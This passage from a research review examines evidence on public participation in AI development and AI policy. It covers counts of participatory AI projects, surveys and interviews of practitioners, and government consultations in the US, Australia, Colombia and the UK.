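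### Does participation change anything?

None of these studies shows what would have happened without the participants. Waddington, Sonnenfeld and colleagues (2019) came closer in *Citizen engagement in public services in low- and middle-income countries* by reviewing only evaluations that compared places that had a participation programme with similar places that had ordinary services. They published a protocol in advance, assessed each study's risk of bias and covered 35 programmes in 20 countries. Some programmes let citizens set budget priorities, while others gave them information about their rights or collected their complaints.

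A meta-analysis combined the results by converting different measurements to a common scale and averaging them. The programmes improved access to services and service quality by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. If results followed a bell curve, this would move a typical community from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.04 to 0.16, excludes zero, so participation can make a difference, though usually a small one.

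The programmes had a larger effect, 0.23 standard deviations, on citizens' engagement, such as attending meetings and contributing to community funds. But Waddington and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on what providers did, including public spending, staff motivation and corruption. It is not clear why services improved anyway. Citizens may have supplied some of the money and effort themselves, or there may have been too few studies to detect a modest change in providers' behaviour.

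Results also varied widely around the average. Programmes worked for services that people receive directly from staff, such as health care, but not for services such as roads. They did better when providers supported them and when organisers ran a series of collaborative meetings rather than a single confrontation. Publishing information about how politicians or providers performed generally didn't improve services.

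The review offers little support for a simple rule about timing. Participatory planning, which comes early, and citizen feedback, which comes late, raised citizens' engagement by similar amounts, and neither had a significant effect on providers. However, Waddington and colleagues did not set out to compare early with late participation. They also rated almost 90 per cent of the outcomes in the non-randomised evaluations, and 35 per cent of the findings in the randomised ones, at high risk of bias.

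### How far the findings apply to AI

George and colleagues' five headings are easy to apply to AI. Researchers have made comparable counts for AI projects, and the headings would also be useful for AI rules. For a law on safety frameworks, one could record separately who chose the risks, who chose the legal duty, who helps to carry it out, who controls the money and who checks compliance. An outside expert who tests a model for dangerous abilities helps with implementation but may have had no say in which abilities the law covers.

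The percentages themselves can't be applied to AI governance. George and colleagues defined a community as people living in one place, and excluded community organisations and administrators who worked there but lived elsewhere. Their 18 per cent therefore doesn't measure how early advocacy groups get involved, and these groups are among the main outside participants in AI policy. Clinic staff also know roughly whom they serve, and a water association can list its members. A frontier model may affect people in dozens of countries, including many who never use it, so it is much harder to say who should take part or whether the participants are representative.

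Waddington and colleagues found a difference between clinics and roads that gives another reason for caution. Patients can complain to the nurse who treated them, but people who use a chatbot every day never meet those who decide how to test it or what the law requires. In that respect, frontier AI governance is more like road-building, where participation by individual citizens did little. Waddington and colleagues suggest that working through civil-society organisations and interest groups may be more effective for such services, which would make the choice of groups more important.

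Research on AI policy also has the weakness of relying on participants' own accounts, which can conflict. A developer may describe a workshop as influential while an advocate calls it a formality. Health researchers can sometimes settle such disputes by comparing villages that had a programme with villages that didn't. Researchers studying the EU's AI Act have no comparable case in which the same law was passed without consultation.

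## Collections of AI projects and surveys of the people who run them

Researchers have also counted how many AI projects involve outsiders at each stage, and two counts seem to contradict each other. In one collection, 10 per cent of projects involved outsiders to shape the system's purpose. In the other, about 65 per cent involved them in formulating the problem.

Both counts rely on coding, the method George and colleagues used for their five headings. A researcher reads the written account of each project and marks which categories fit. For example, a company might build a tool to screen job applications. If applicants helped decide whether the tool should rank candidates or only flag missing documents, the coder would record participation in problem formulation. If they tried out a finished version, the coder would record participation in evaluation. As in the health reviews, the totals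 depend on the rules for including projects, the definitions used and what the teams wrote down.

### Eighty projects from computing research

Delgado and colleagues searched the proceedings of computing conferences, including the leading AI ones, for articles that combined terms such as "participatory" or "co-design" with terms such as "machine learning". They kept articles that described designing an AI system with participatory methods and left out those that only called for participation or criticised it. This gave them 80 articles on systems for education, health care, public services and other uses. Two of the researchers coded the articles and resolved disagreements by discussion.

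In all 80 projects, stakeholders helped shape the user interface, for example by suggesting how the system should explain its results. Only 8 projects involved them with the goal of shaping the system's scope and purpose. There were also 8 projects, some of which may be the same, that let stakeholders contribute to the model itself, for instance to what it should optimise or what score should trigger a decision.

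Participation was usually brief. In 68 of the 80 projects, teams asked about people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, and 57 of these teams engaged people only once. Three projects involved community members from beginning to end. In 74 projects, project leaders chose most of the participants, often selecting people they presumed to have a certain background or who were easy to reach.

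None of the projects let participants reject AI as a solution. Delgado and colleagues explain that these were AI projects by definition, so the finding is weak evidence of how often the public can stop a system. If residents persuade a city not to buy an algorithm, there is no system for a computing paper to describe. A collection of finished designs will therefore miss some of the most influential early participation.

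### 131 projects with a documented say

Mushkani combined 95 projects from a review by Magaña and Shilton with further cases from research and practice. The added cases include community-governed language technologies and public registers in which cities list the algorithms they use. The version published in 2026 has 131 projects, mainly from public, civic and humanitarian settings.

To qualify, a project needed an AI component and a documented way for affected people, community representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions. These could be decisions about how to define the problem, the data, the model, the conditions of deployment or oversight. User testing alone was not enough. Mushkani then recorded every stage of participation described in the documents.

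| Stage | Projects | Share of the 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

The counts add up to 333, or about two and a half stages per project. Since 85 and 72 together exceed 131, at least 26 projects must appear under both problem formulation and governance. So the 65 per cent includes many projects where people took part both early and late, and it doesn't show at which stage they had more effect.

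"Governance" here mostly means the oversight of particular systems, so the 55 per cent is easy to mistake for a figure about laws. The collection contains only 6 public consultations, compared with 39 community-led initiatives, so it has few examples of what happens when a ministry posts a draft rule online and invites comments.

### How 10 and 65 per cent can both be right

The share is 10 per cent (8 of 80) for Delgado and colleagues and about 65 per cent (85 of 131) for Mushkani. Much of the gap could come from how each study selected projects. Delgado and colleagues included projects that used participatory methods, however little the participants could change, whereas Mushkani included only those with a documented route to influence, which excluded many that would have lowered the percentage.

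A rough calculation with the 80 computing projects shows how much this can matter. Stakeholders had a say in the system's purpose in eight projects and in the model in eight. If we keep only these projects, between 8 and 16 remain, depending on how far the two groups overlap, and those in which stakeholders had a say in the purpose make up between 50 and 100 per cent of them. Mushkani's rule is broader, because it also admits projects in which stakeholders had a say over data, deployment or oversight. But the calculation shows that a stricter admission rule can produce a gap this large by itself.

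The two collections also draw on different kinds of writing. Researchers presenting at a computing conference have reason to describe an interface in detail, while a charity explaining its work to funders may focus on how the community defined the need. Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed projects described outside computing conferences, including in policy institutes' reports. Mushkani relied on what organisations had made public, mostly in English or German, and almost half of the records come from North America and Europe.

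The categories also differ. Delgado and colleagues recorded whether a team involved people to shape a system's scope and purpose, while Mushkani recorded whether the documents placed participation at the problem formulation stage, which could be a weaker condition. For example, residents might explain what is wrong with their bus service after the city has decided to build a model that predicts delays. Depending on the wording of the documents, a coder could count this as problem formulation, even though the residents had no say in the model's purpose. The tuberculosis review's broad heading for identifying problems created a similar difficulty.

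But weak records don't explain the gap. Mushkani kept some borderline cases in which participation could only be inferred from governance documents, and marked 24 of the 131 records as candidates for review. Even if all 24 were among the 85 projects that list problem formulation, removing them would leave 61 of 107 projects that list it, or 57 per cent.

The figures of 10 per cent published in 2023 and 65 per cent published in 2026 do not establish that early participation rose, because the projects they cover overlap in time. Mushkani's go back to 2006, and 35 of them began before 2021. Mushkani also warns that the figures describe the dataset and are not unbiased estimates of how common any feature is among participatory AI projects. Finding a trend would require applying the same rules to projects from successive years. Even then, older projects would be harder to find, because organisations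 take down or change the web pages that describe them.

A year before publishing the 131 records, Mushkani and four co-authors reviewed the literature in *Co-Producing AI* and reached a conclusion much closer to the 10 per cent. They wrote that most participatory efforts consult people during a single phase or for short-term input, while experts keep control of defining the problem. The review was not a new count, but its conclusion is compatible with the later collection, because early participation may be common among projects that give people a documented say and rare among AI projects generally.

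For this reason, the 10 per cent figure better indicates what happens when academic teams describe their own work as participatory, while the 65 per cent figure is more useful as evidence of what is feasible. Dozens of projects have involved outsiders while the problem was still being formulated, so an organiser can't easily claim that AI is too technical for outsiders to take part that early.

Neither collection shows what would have happened without the participants, nor does George and colleagues' review. The collections also code each project as one unit, so a neighbourhood chatbot counts as much as a system that decides benefit claims for a whole country.

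### What AI practitioners say they do

Companies publish little about how they involve outsiders, so analysing published projects reveals little about commercial practice. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) asked practitioners directly. They first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, Amnesty International and the Alan Turing Institute, to find out why they recommend involving stakeholders. Twenty-six of the organisations wanted stakeholder involvement to shift some decision-making power towards the people AI affects.

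The researchers then surveyed 130 people who said they had worked on AI systems, and interviewed ten of them. Most questions concerned one particular system each respondent had worked on, which made it harder to describe good intentions instead of actual practice. Respondents could choose several reasons for involving stakeholders. The most common were to understand their needs (58 per cent) or concerns (52 per cent), to make the system more usable (48 per cent) and to meet customers' expectations better (41 per cent). Only 14 per cent wanted to increase public trust, and 11 per cent wanted to give agency to the people the system affected.

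The choice of participants followed the same commercial logic. Typical end users took part in 58 per cent of cases and outside subject experts in 23 per cent. Some 32 per cent of respondents expected their system to affect people who didn't use it, but only 11 per cent had involved such people. Similarly, 28 per cent expected it to affect the general public, but only 4 per cent had involved the public.

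About five of the 130 people (4 per cent) had involved the general public. Even if all five were among the roughly 36 who expected an effect on the public, only about one in seven of those 36 had involved it. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams involved a group more often when they expected to affect it, and found no significant difference. With only about five cases for the general public, though, the test could have missed a real difference for that group.

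The evidence on timing is less direct. The most common methods were testing prototypes (42 per cent) and testing usability (41 per cent), which teams usually do once they have settled a system's objective and main features. Eight of the ten interviewees confirmed that most outside involvement came late, when there was something to show. Kallina and colleagues inferred that teams mostly involve stakeholders when only smaller changes are possible. The inference is reasonable, but ten interviews are too few to estimate what share of AI developers consult late.

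The sample has other limits. Ninety-nine of the 130 respondents came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the rest through the researchers' online networks. About 78 per cent had worked on AI for three years or less. Most of the systems they described were for internal use at their own or a customer's organisation, so few are likely to have been frontier models. Kallina and colleagues suspect their recruitment attracted people already interested in involving stakeholders. If so, stakeholder involvement may be even rarer outside the sample.

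A survey of individuals can also miss participation that happens elsewhere in the company. An engineer may not know that the policy team met a disability group before the project began, although a meeting the engineer never heard about is less likely to have changed the engineer's work.

### Why teams ask late or not at all

Interviews explain these patterns better than counts do. Kallina and colleagues interviewed ten people. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had written articles in their collection. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with nine people who worked in commercial AI labs and three outside experts on participation.

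One explanation is that the teams often don't choose what to build. Nearly all the practitioners Kallina and colleagues interviewed said that managers at their own company or a customer's had set the system's objective. None had developed it with future users or other affected people, although three had used outside input to check whether an objective was worth pursuing. The interviewees in Delgado and colleagues' study similarly said that stakeholders could often discuss how to deploy AI but not whether to. In such cases, the team running a workshop doesn't control the main decision, however early it holds the workshop.

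Early findings can also be unwelcome. Eight of the ten people Kallina and colleagues interviewed saw potential conflicts between what stakeholders might say and their organisation's commercial interests, and seven saw conflicts with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One described pressure to obtain answers that matched management's goals. An employee of a large company told Groves and colleagues about being sent back to participants to "get a different answer". These two accounts don't establish how common the practice is, but a coder who read only the final report of either project would probably have recorded successful participation.

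Money and time also limit participation. University researchers told Delgado and colleagues that building relationships with a community takes longer than a semester, and often longer than a grant lasts. One industry interviewee admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues think token participation can be worse than none when it strengthens the people who already have power or replaces more meaningful participation.

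The people in AI labs who told Groves and colleagues about these obstacles were mostly sympathetic to participation. They said that nobody was clearly responsible for it and that colleagues who tried it got little recognition. The method they mentioned most often was consulting outsiders, usually experts rather than members of the public. Groves and colleagues concluded that participation in the labs was piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect.

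Labs also had reasons not to publish what they did. One interviewee thought describing a method in detail might give away intellectual property, and others worried about publicity. The shortage of public examples is therefore weak evidence that labs weren't using participatory methods. Groves and colleagues still thought labs most likely made little use of them, since even people known to be interested in the subject struggled to describe examples from their own companies.

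These interviews are now dated. Groves and colleagues held them between September 2022 and January 2023, when generative AI was only beginning to reach a wide public, and some developers have since run trials of public input. The sample was also small and partly self-selected. The researchers sent 47 direct invitations, and 12 people explicitly declined, a few of them citing burnout.

Interviewees found it easier to consult people about a product with a clear use than about a general-purpose model, and this obstacle may have grown since then. One recalled a project in which members of the public discussed the possible benefits and harms of AI models at a high level. The discussion lacked focus, and the company did not think it had a useful impact. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that people can keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model after its release. The interviewee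 suggested starting with specific technologies and then moving on to wider effects. This would give people something concrete to discuss, though whoever picked the examples would also influence which harms came up.

### Stand-ins for the people affected

When teams can't or won't reach the people a system affects, they often use substitutes. Delgado and colleagues found this both in the articles and in their interviews. In one education project, adults such as teachers played the part of children to help design a robot's behavior. One company asked employees from a particular background to represent other people with similar backgrounds. The interviewee who described this admitted that people who work for a technology company may be unusual in other ways.

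Some teams used design researchers as intermediaries between engineers and participants, hoping they could explain the technology and relay participants' concerns. But the design researchers also decided whom to invite and what to pass on, and one interviewee who worked on algorithms hardly got to talk to participants.

Other teams trained a model on people's choices and let it vote for them. One interviewee had worked on a system for allocating resources that learned from participants' choices between pairs of options. Many began by favouring whatever was closest to them, then wondered whether poverty and income should matter more, and ended with different priorities. A model trained on their first answers would have represented opinions they no longer held. The team could have asked again later, but people's views might have changed again by then.

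Stand-ins make coding less reliable, because an article may report that a project included "the patient perspective" when no patient took part. They may also be less accountable than civil-society groups. An employee picked to speak for a community answers to the employer, while an advocacy group may have members who can replace its leaders or leave.

### Public agencies

In *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) found little sign in the Netherlands that governments involve citizens more than companies do, even though governments answer to voters and don't have to sell a product. The stakes were well known there after Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that led the government to resign in 2021.

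The researchers interviewed three developers, five managers and three advisers who had worked on public-sector algorithms, ten of them in social security and one in education. Each interviewee discussed one system, and the researchers coded the transcripts for who did what in each phase. They found that citizens were "structurally absent" throughout.

Policymakers and experts in the relevant field were also less involved than developers, who took on advisory work for which they sometimes lacked the skills. This complicates the common view that officials exclude the public to keep control. If a developer decides which personal data counts as a warning sign of fraud, a citizen who gets a meeting with the policymaker may still not reach the person making that decision.

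Dankloff and colleagues set out to study communication among the people who build and use these systems, not communication with the public, so their finding about citizens needs some care. They didn't interview citizens or groups that represent them, and a council might have held a public meeting that none of the 11 interviewees mentioned. The interviews are better evidence that citizens' views weren't reaching the teams than that nobody had asked for them. With only 11 interviewees, the study also can't establish how often this happens across Dutch government, let alone elsewhere.

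Mushkani's collection gives a more favourable impression of the public sector, partly because agencies with public registers and feedback channels are easy to find online. However, a register that lets citizens comment on an algorithm after deployment doesn't mean that anyone consulted them when the agency decided to buy it.

### From building a system to making policy

All of these studies concern AI systems and the organisations that build or use them, so their percentages can't be applied to the making of laws and regulations. A company that builds a hiring tool can change the tool's purpose after one meeting, while a legislature needs a majority to make a change, and agencies then interpret what it passed. But a legislature can also ban a use of AI altogether, an option that none of the 80 projects in Delgado and colleagues' collection gave its participants.

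The developer's role also changes when a government writes rules for AI. In a design project, the developer runs the process and decides whether to listen. In rulemaking, the developer is one of the parties trying to influence the result, often against groups that want stricter rules. Most design studies therefore can't show how well public input competes with lobbying, because nobody was lobbying against it.

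A law that requires companies to involve people links participation in policy with participation in design. Kallina and colleagues suggest requiring an impact assessment at the very start of a project, in which the developer would have to report how affected communities helped to set its objective. Their survey offers some support for this approach. Only 28 per cent of respondents involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked this among their most important reasons. Most of the interviewees in Groves and colleagues' study also wanted some kind of regulation to encourage participation, although one expected companies to look for ways around it. Unless the law specified which decisions people must be able to change, a developer could comply by relabelling the usability tests it already runs.

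## Government consultations on AI and what came of them

Answering a consultation is probably the easiest way for someone outside government to take part in making a government's rules for AI. Consultations also leave more evidence than workshops inside companies. Many governments publish the questions, the replies and the resulting policy, so researchers can compare the three. Aaronson and Moreno chose to study the United States, Australia and Colombia partly because all three published comments, whereas some governments, such as Canada's, withhold them for privacy reasons.

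### Two ways to study a consultation

The simpler method is to describe the replies. Researchers sort them by sender and may also record what each sender asked for or what evidence they cited. This shows who had access and how they used it, even if the government never acts on the subject.

To learn whether the replies made a difference, researchers can measure preference attainment, or how close the final text comes to what each participant wanted. They identify the issues in dispute, record each participant's position on every issue, and measure its distance from the draft and from the final text. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), coded what non-state actors wanted from AI regulation in the European Union. Measuring preference attainment also requires comparing such positions with the drafts and the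 law.

Suppose a draft rule gives AI developers 15 days to report a serious incident. An industry association asks for 30 days and a consumer group asks for 5. If the final rule allows 20, it has moved five days toward the association's request and away from the consumer group's. If the final rule stays at 15, neither group has changed it, but a researcher who never saw the draft might conclude that the consumer group had more influence because its request was closer to the final text.

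Even with the draft, the method measures agreement, which can have causes other than influence. Officials may have picked 20 days to match another law. The association may have wanted 20 all along and asked for 30 to leave room to bargain. The consumer group may have stopped officials from going to 30, in which case it had influence despite losing ground. Tran and colleagues note that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued, for similar reasons, that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself prove regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape rules for their own benefit.

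Preference attainment also requires a draft or some other record of what officials first intended. Governments often consult on AI before either exists. Researchers therefore have the least to measure influence against in these early consultations, which may offer the most room for it.

### What commenters send to American agencies

In the United States, a federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must generally publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final rule. Agencies also publish requests for information, which ask for views without proposing a rule. Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, for notices of both kinds about AI. Their sample has 40 dockets, or case files, from 10 agencies. It includes only dockets where the agency responded with something such as guidance or a report, so it can't show how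 often agencies ask for comments and then do nothing.

The 40 dockets attracted 13,698 comments, but the researchers analysed only 2,664 (19 per cent). They removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them written by individuals, because earlier research had suggested that very short comments rarely contain much substance. They also removed near-identical comments from mass campaigns, supplementary attachments and files with little readable text.

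Individuals therefore sent at least 61 per cent of all the comments, yet businesses were the largest group in the filtered collection, with 709. The filter suits a study of citations because one-paragraph comments have little room for them. But using the 2,664 filtered comments to describe who takes part in American AI policy would badly underestimate the public's share. Short comments can also contain useful information. An illustrator, for example, may need only a hundred words to explain that her clients now use a system trained on her drawings.

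Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the citations and checked the results against 101 documents they had annotated by hand. They compared comments of equal length from different types of commenter, allowing for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented more than once. According to their statistical model, a business comment of typical length contains about four citations. The third column below multiplies that figure by each group's ratio.

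| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles relative to business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 9.3 | 3.39 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 | 8.16 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 | 5.57 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 | 1.13 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 | 0.61 |

These results are evidence against one version of the theory that officials depend on firms for information. In this version, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called information capture, well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments. Businesses mostly cited websites, and cited research articles 83 per cent less often.

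There are reasons to be cautious about this interpretation. Tran and colleagues didn't know what the websites contained, and some may have contained companies' technical reports. Trade associations, which typically represent industry, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so firms may leave the legal argument to their associations. Companies also have other channels, including lobbying and testimony to Congress, and those that brief officials in person have less need to cite sources in written comments.

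Tran and colleagues go further and call civil-society groups "honest brokers", the science-policy scholar Roger Pielke's term for experts who widen the range of options before a decision-maker. They class businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow that range. Their data can't support these labels because, as they acknowledge, they did not record which options each comment favoured. A group could cite fifty sources and still argue for only one option, such as a ban.

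In the same study, more than half of 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8 per cent of all the self-citations. The 38 included 13 civil-society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. Some of this concentration probably comes from organisations that answer many consultations at length, but self-citation still varied widely between organisations after the researchers allowed for comment length and total citations.

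Tran and colleagues' counts indicate that universities refer to their own research most often, although their discussion suggests that businesses do. About 40 per cent of the research that university commenters cited came from their own institutions, compared with 16 per cent for businesses. Preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, made up about 64 per cent of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 49 per cent for civil-society groups and 39 per cent for universities.

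Errors in sorting organisations into types weaken all the comparisons between groups. The automated system used for the sorting classified 84 of 100 organisations correctly in a test, although the researchers kept only its high-confidence classifications and sorted some others by hand. Random errors would tend to make the groups look more alike than they are, so the gap between businesses and civil society may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

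None of this measures the comments' influence. Many of the 40 dockets have not led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to compare the comments with.

### Whether comments change American rules

Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Universities and civil-society groups supply this kind of material. If agencies acted on that preference, a well-documented comment from a small charity could compete with one from a large company.

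Research on federal rules in general gives less reason for optimism. According to Tran and colleagues, early studies found little evidence that business had disproportionate influence. Later studies with more data, by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. More recent studies have used software to compare large numbers of comments with the final rules and found weak associations at best.

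Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

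Love's and Yackee's findings can both be true. Suppose an agency cites 90 comments in explaining a rule. On Love's figures, it would cite about 60 without changing the text and about 30 with some change. Businesses could have submitted most of the 30, as Yackee's findings suggest, and many of the 60. A researcher who measured influence by counting citations would then greatly overstate what businesses achieved, even though they achieved more than anyone else. The agency might also have made some of the changes linked to the 30 without those comments.

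Love's figures come from a procedure in which the law requires agencies to consider comments. Many AI consultations are requests for information that lead only to a report, so officials may have less reason even to acknowledge the comments they receive.

### Three governments ask about AI

Aaronson and Moreno's three cases show how much the replies to a consultation depend on how a government asks. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about models with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and publishing them lets others run and modify the model. Australia's industry department asked about safe and responsible AI in general, and Colombia's science ministry asked about a draft national roadmap.

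| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 326 | 510 (447 published) | 73 |
| Individuals | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| Companies and trade associations | 12% | 30% | 25% |
| Universities and think tanks | 8% | 15% | 58% |
| Non-profit groups | 5% | 15% | 4% |
| Result | Report, July 2024 | Interim response, 17 January 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 |

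The Australian percentages are shares of the published submissions. The Colombian percentages are harder to interpret because the form asked respondents more about their sector and expertise than about the organisation they spoke for. A professor who answered in a personal capacity would probably count as an individual in the American figures and as academia in the Colombian ones. Colombia's 1 per cent for individuals therefore doesn't mean that hardly anyone there replied for themselves. But only three respondents came from civil-society organisations, which is low even allowing for this difference in classification.

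Colombia gave people just over a week to comment. The ministry had released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The NTIA allowed five weeks and asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Most respondents left most of these unanswered. The agency announced the consultation in the Federal Register and in speeches at Washington think tanks, and there is little sign that it reached out to anyone else.

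Australia made more effort. Besides a two-month consultation, it held a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables for about 200 more, though it released no details of who attended. People may also have been more willing to reply because, during the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme through which the government had unlawfully pursued welfare recipients for debts.

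Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three governments for hearing from far less than 1 per cent of their populations. This standard is demanding, and perhaps the wrong one. One per cent of Americans would be more than three million people, and officials could learn little from the last million replies that they hadn't learned from the first few thousand. It matters more whether respondents included people with something distinctive to report, such as those whom an automated system had wrongly accused of owing money.

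The researchers judged what governments did with the replies using an extended version of the IAP2 spectrum, which adds the levels "acknowledge" and "responsive" between "consult" and "involve". They placed all three countries at "acknowledge", not "responsive", because they thought none had really changed its policy as a result of the comments.

The evidence for giving these consultations the same placing varies a good deal. In a speech on 21 March, the head of the NTIA in the United States said the agency had "listened to concerns", but he did not specify them, and the deadline for comments was still six days away. Aaronson and Moreno found that the agency's report mentioned the consultation without showing how the comments had affected it. There was also no draft to compare with the report, so any influence the comments had would be hard to detect.

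Colombia did publish a draft, which makes its case easier to judge. The ministry told the researchers by email that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant contributions. But the final roadmap came out six days after the consultation closed, kept the draft's structure and content, and identified no changes that came from the public. The ministry had enough time to read the 73 replies and make corrections, but hardly enough to rethink the roadmap. It had already consulted academics, industry leaders and others, so any outside influence on the roadmap probably came from them.

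Australia arguably deserves a higher placing. In its interim response, the government matched concerns in the submissions with planned measures and took up suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance industry body and an anonymous individual, among others. Officials linked a temporary expert group on AI guardrails to submissions that had asked for specialist oversight. Aaronson and Moreno report all this but do not label Australia "responsive". That is understandable if the government had planned to appoint experts anyway, but their evidence does not show whether it had. The group operated only until September 2024.

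The American and Colombian governments may not have reached even the "consult" level as IAP2 defines it, because that level includes a promise to report how the public's input influenced the decision.

### Britain's consultation on copyright and AI

The British government made influence easier to trace by announcing in advance what it wanted to do. In December 2024 it asked how copyright law should treat the training of AI models, often on billions of copyright works. British law generally requires permission to copy a work. It makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, but only for non-commercial research. The consultation offered four options. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress statement to Parliament, gives the preferences of the 10,112 people and organisations that replied through its online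 survey.

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| 1. Strengthen copyright by requiring licences in all cases | 88% |
| 2. Allow data mining for any purpose | 0.5% |
| 3. Allow it unless the rights holder opts out, with transparency measures (the government's preference) | 3% |

The other 1.5 per cent expressed no preference. More than 1,400 further replies came by email, for a total of 11,520.

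The result doesn't depend on the template letters that interested organisations had circulated, which just under a third of all the replies drew on. Even if templates accounted for a full third of the total, or 3,840 replies, and all of these came through the online survey and backed option 1, removing them would still leave option 1 with about 81 per cent and option 3 with about 5 per cent.

A more serious limitation is that respondents were self-selected. Most replies came from creators and the creative industries, who strongly opposed option 3, while most technology respondents favoured option 3 or option 2. The 88 per cent therefore reflects how many people on each side replied, not what the British public thinks.

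Thousands of individual writers, artists and performers took part, although Olson argued that large groups are hard to organise. Templates may help explain the turnout, because a union or trade body can write a letter once and each member then needs only a few minutes to send it. In the United States, research cited by Tran and colleagues has found that such mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules. In Britain, about eighty intellectual property staff read every reply without using AI or other automated tools.

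On 18 March 2026, the UK government dropped its preference for option 3. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three reasons: the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and in other countries. The government didn't adopt option 1 or anything else in its place, but promised to gather more evidence and consider other approaches. The accompanying *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* put no monetary value on the costs and benefits of any option.

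### Who got what they asked for

Coding the replies by issue gives a more sensible result than coding them by option, because many supporters of option 1 were also content with existing copyright law. They wanted better enforcement, mainly through rules that would force developers to disclose what they had trained on. First preferences alone make the outcome look perverse, since the law stays as it is for now, which was option 0. Only 7 per cent of online respondents chose that option, or 10 per cent in a later count that included emails.

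The creative industries got what they wanted on the opt-out exception, at least for now. Several developers of general-purpose models also opposed it, because they thought an easy opt-out would leave the exception with little practical effect, and they wanted option 2 instead. OpenAI worried about having to carry out a new legal review for each training run. The government therefore abandoned a compromise that had lost support on both sides, which was easier than defying one side to satisfy the other.

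The outcome on transparency is so far closer to what technology companies wanted. Creative industries strongly supported a legal duty to disclose training material. Technology respondents had mixed views, and many preferred voluntary or light-touch measures. The government proposed to work with industry and experts on best practice, which might inform later legislation. Phelan asked for a statutory duty in *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament with more than 10,000 signatures. Ministers replied in August 2026 by again promising to look at best practice.

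The group that sent most of the replies blocked a change it disliked but has not obtained the change it wanted. Blocking was easier because it required no government action. A disclosure duty would require drafting a law, specifying how much detail developers must publish, and setting up enforcement. Bachrach and Baratz criticised researchers for looking only at who starts policies and who vetoes them. Here, such researchers would see the veto but could easily miss the decision to leave transparency to best practice.

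A smaller dispute concerned British law's protection of some works that a computer generates without a human author. Most people who answered the question wanted to end that protection for works created solely by AI, and here the government did propose to remove it, adding that it had no evidence that the protection was still valuable. The replies may have persuaded officials, or officials may already have doubted the protection and found no reason in the replies to keep it.

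### Did the replies cause the reversal?

The government listed the consultation among its reasons, but other pressures also favoured the same decision. Squire Patton Boggs' *UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that well-known figures in the creative industries campaigned against any use of copyright works for training without explicit consent. While the consultation was still open, copyright also became a major point of dispute over a data bill before Parliament. To settle the dispute, the government agreed to publish an impact assessment and a report on AI and copyright by 18 March 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026), ministers had already acknowledged that naming a preference was an error.

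These causes cannot be separated cleanly. The campaign urged people to oppose the kind of change the consultation proposed, and campaigners and members of the House of Lords could then quote the totals. Without the campaign, the consultation might have received a few hundred expert replies divided between the two sides. Ministers could have dismissed the campaign as the work of a few celebrities if there had been no consultation. The consultation probably influenced the reversal by providing a count of the opposition, even if no single reply changed an official's mind.

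The government also consulted a much smaller group of people. It held three ministerial roundtables between July and September 2025, then set up four technical working groups with more than 50 members from the creative industries, research and technology, including AI developers. One working group met in December to discuss what legal transparency duties might include. Its members could help work out what a duty would require, whereas survey respondents could express a preference between four options. The members may have represented the 11,520 respondents well, but if Britain passes a disclosure law, a researcher who examines only the consultation replies will miss where much of its detail came from.

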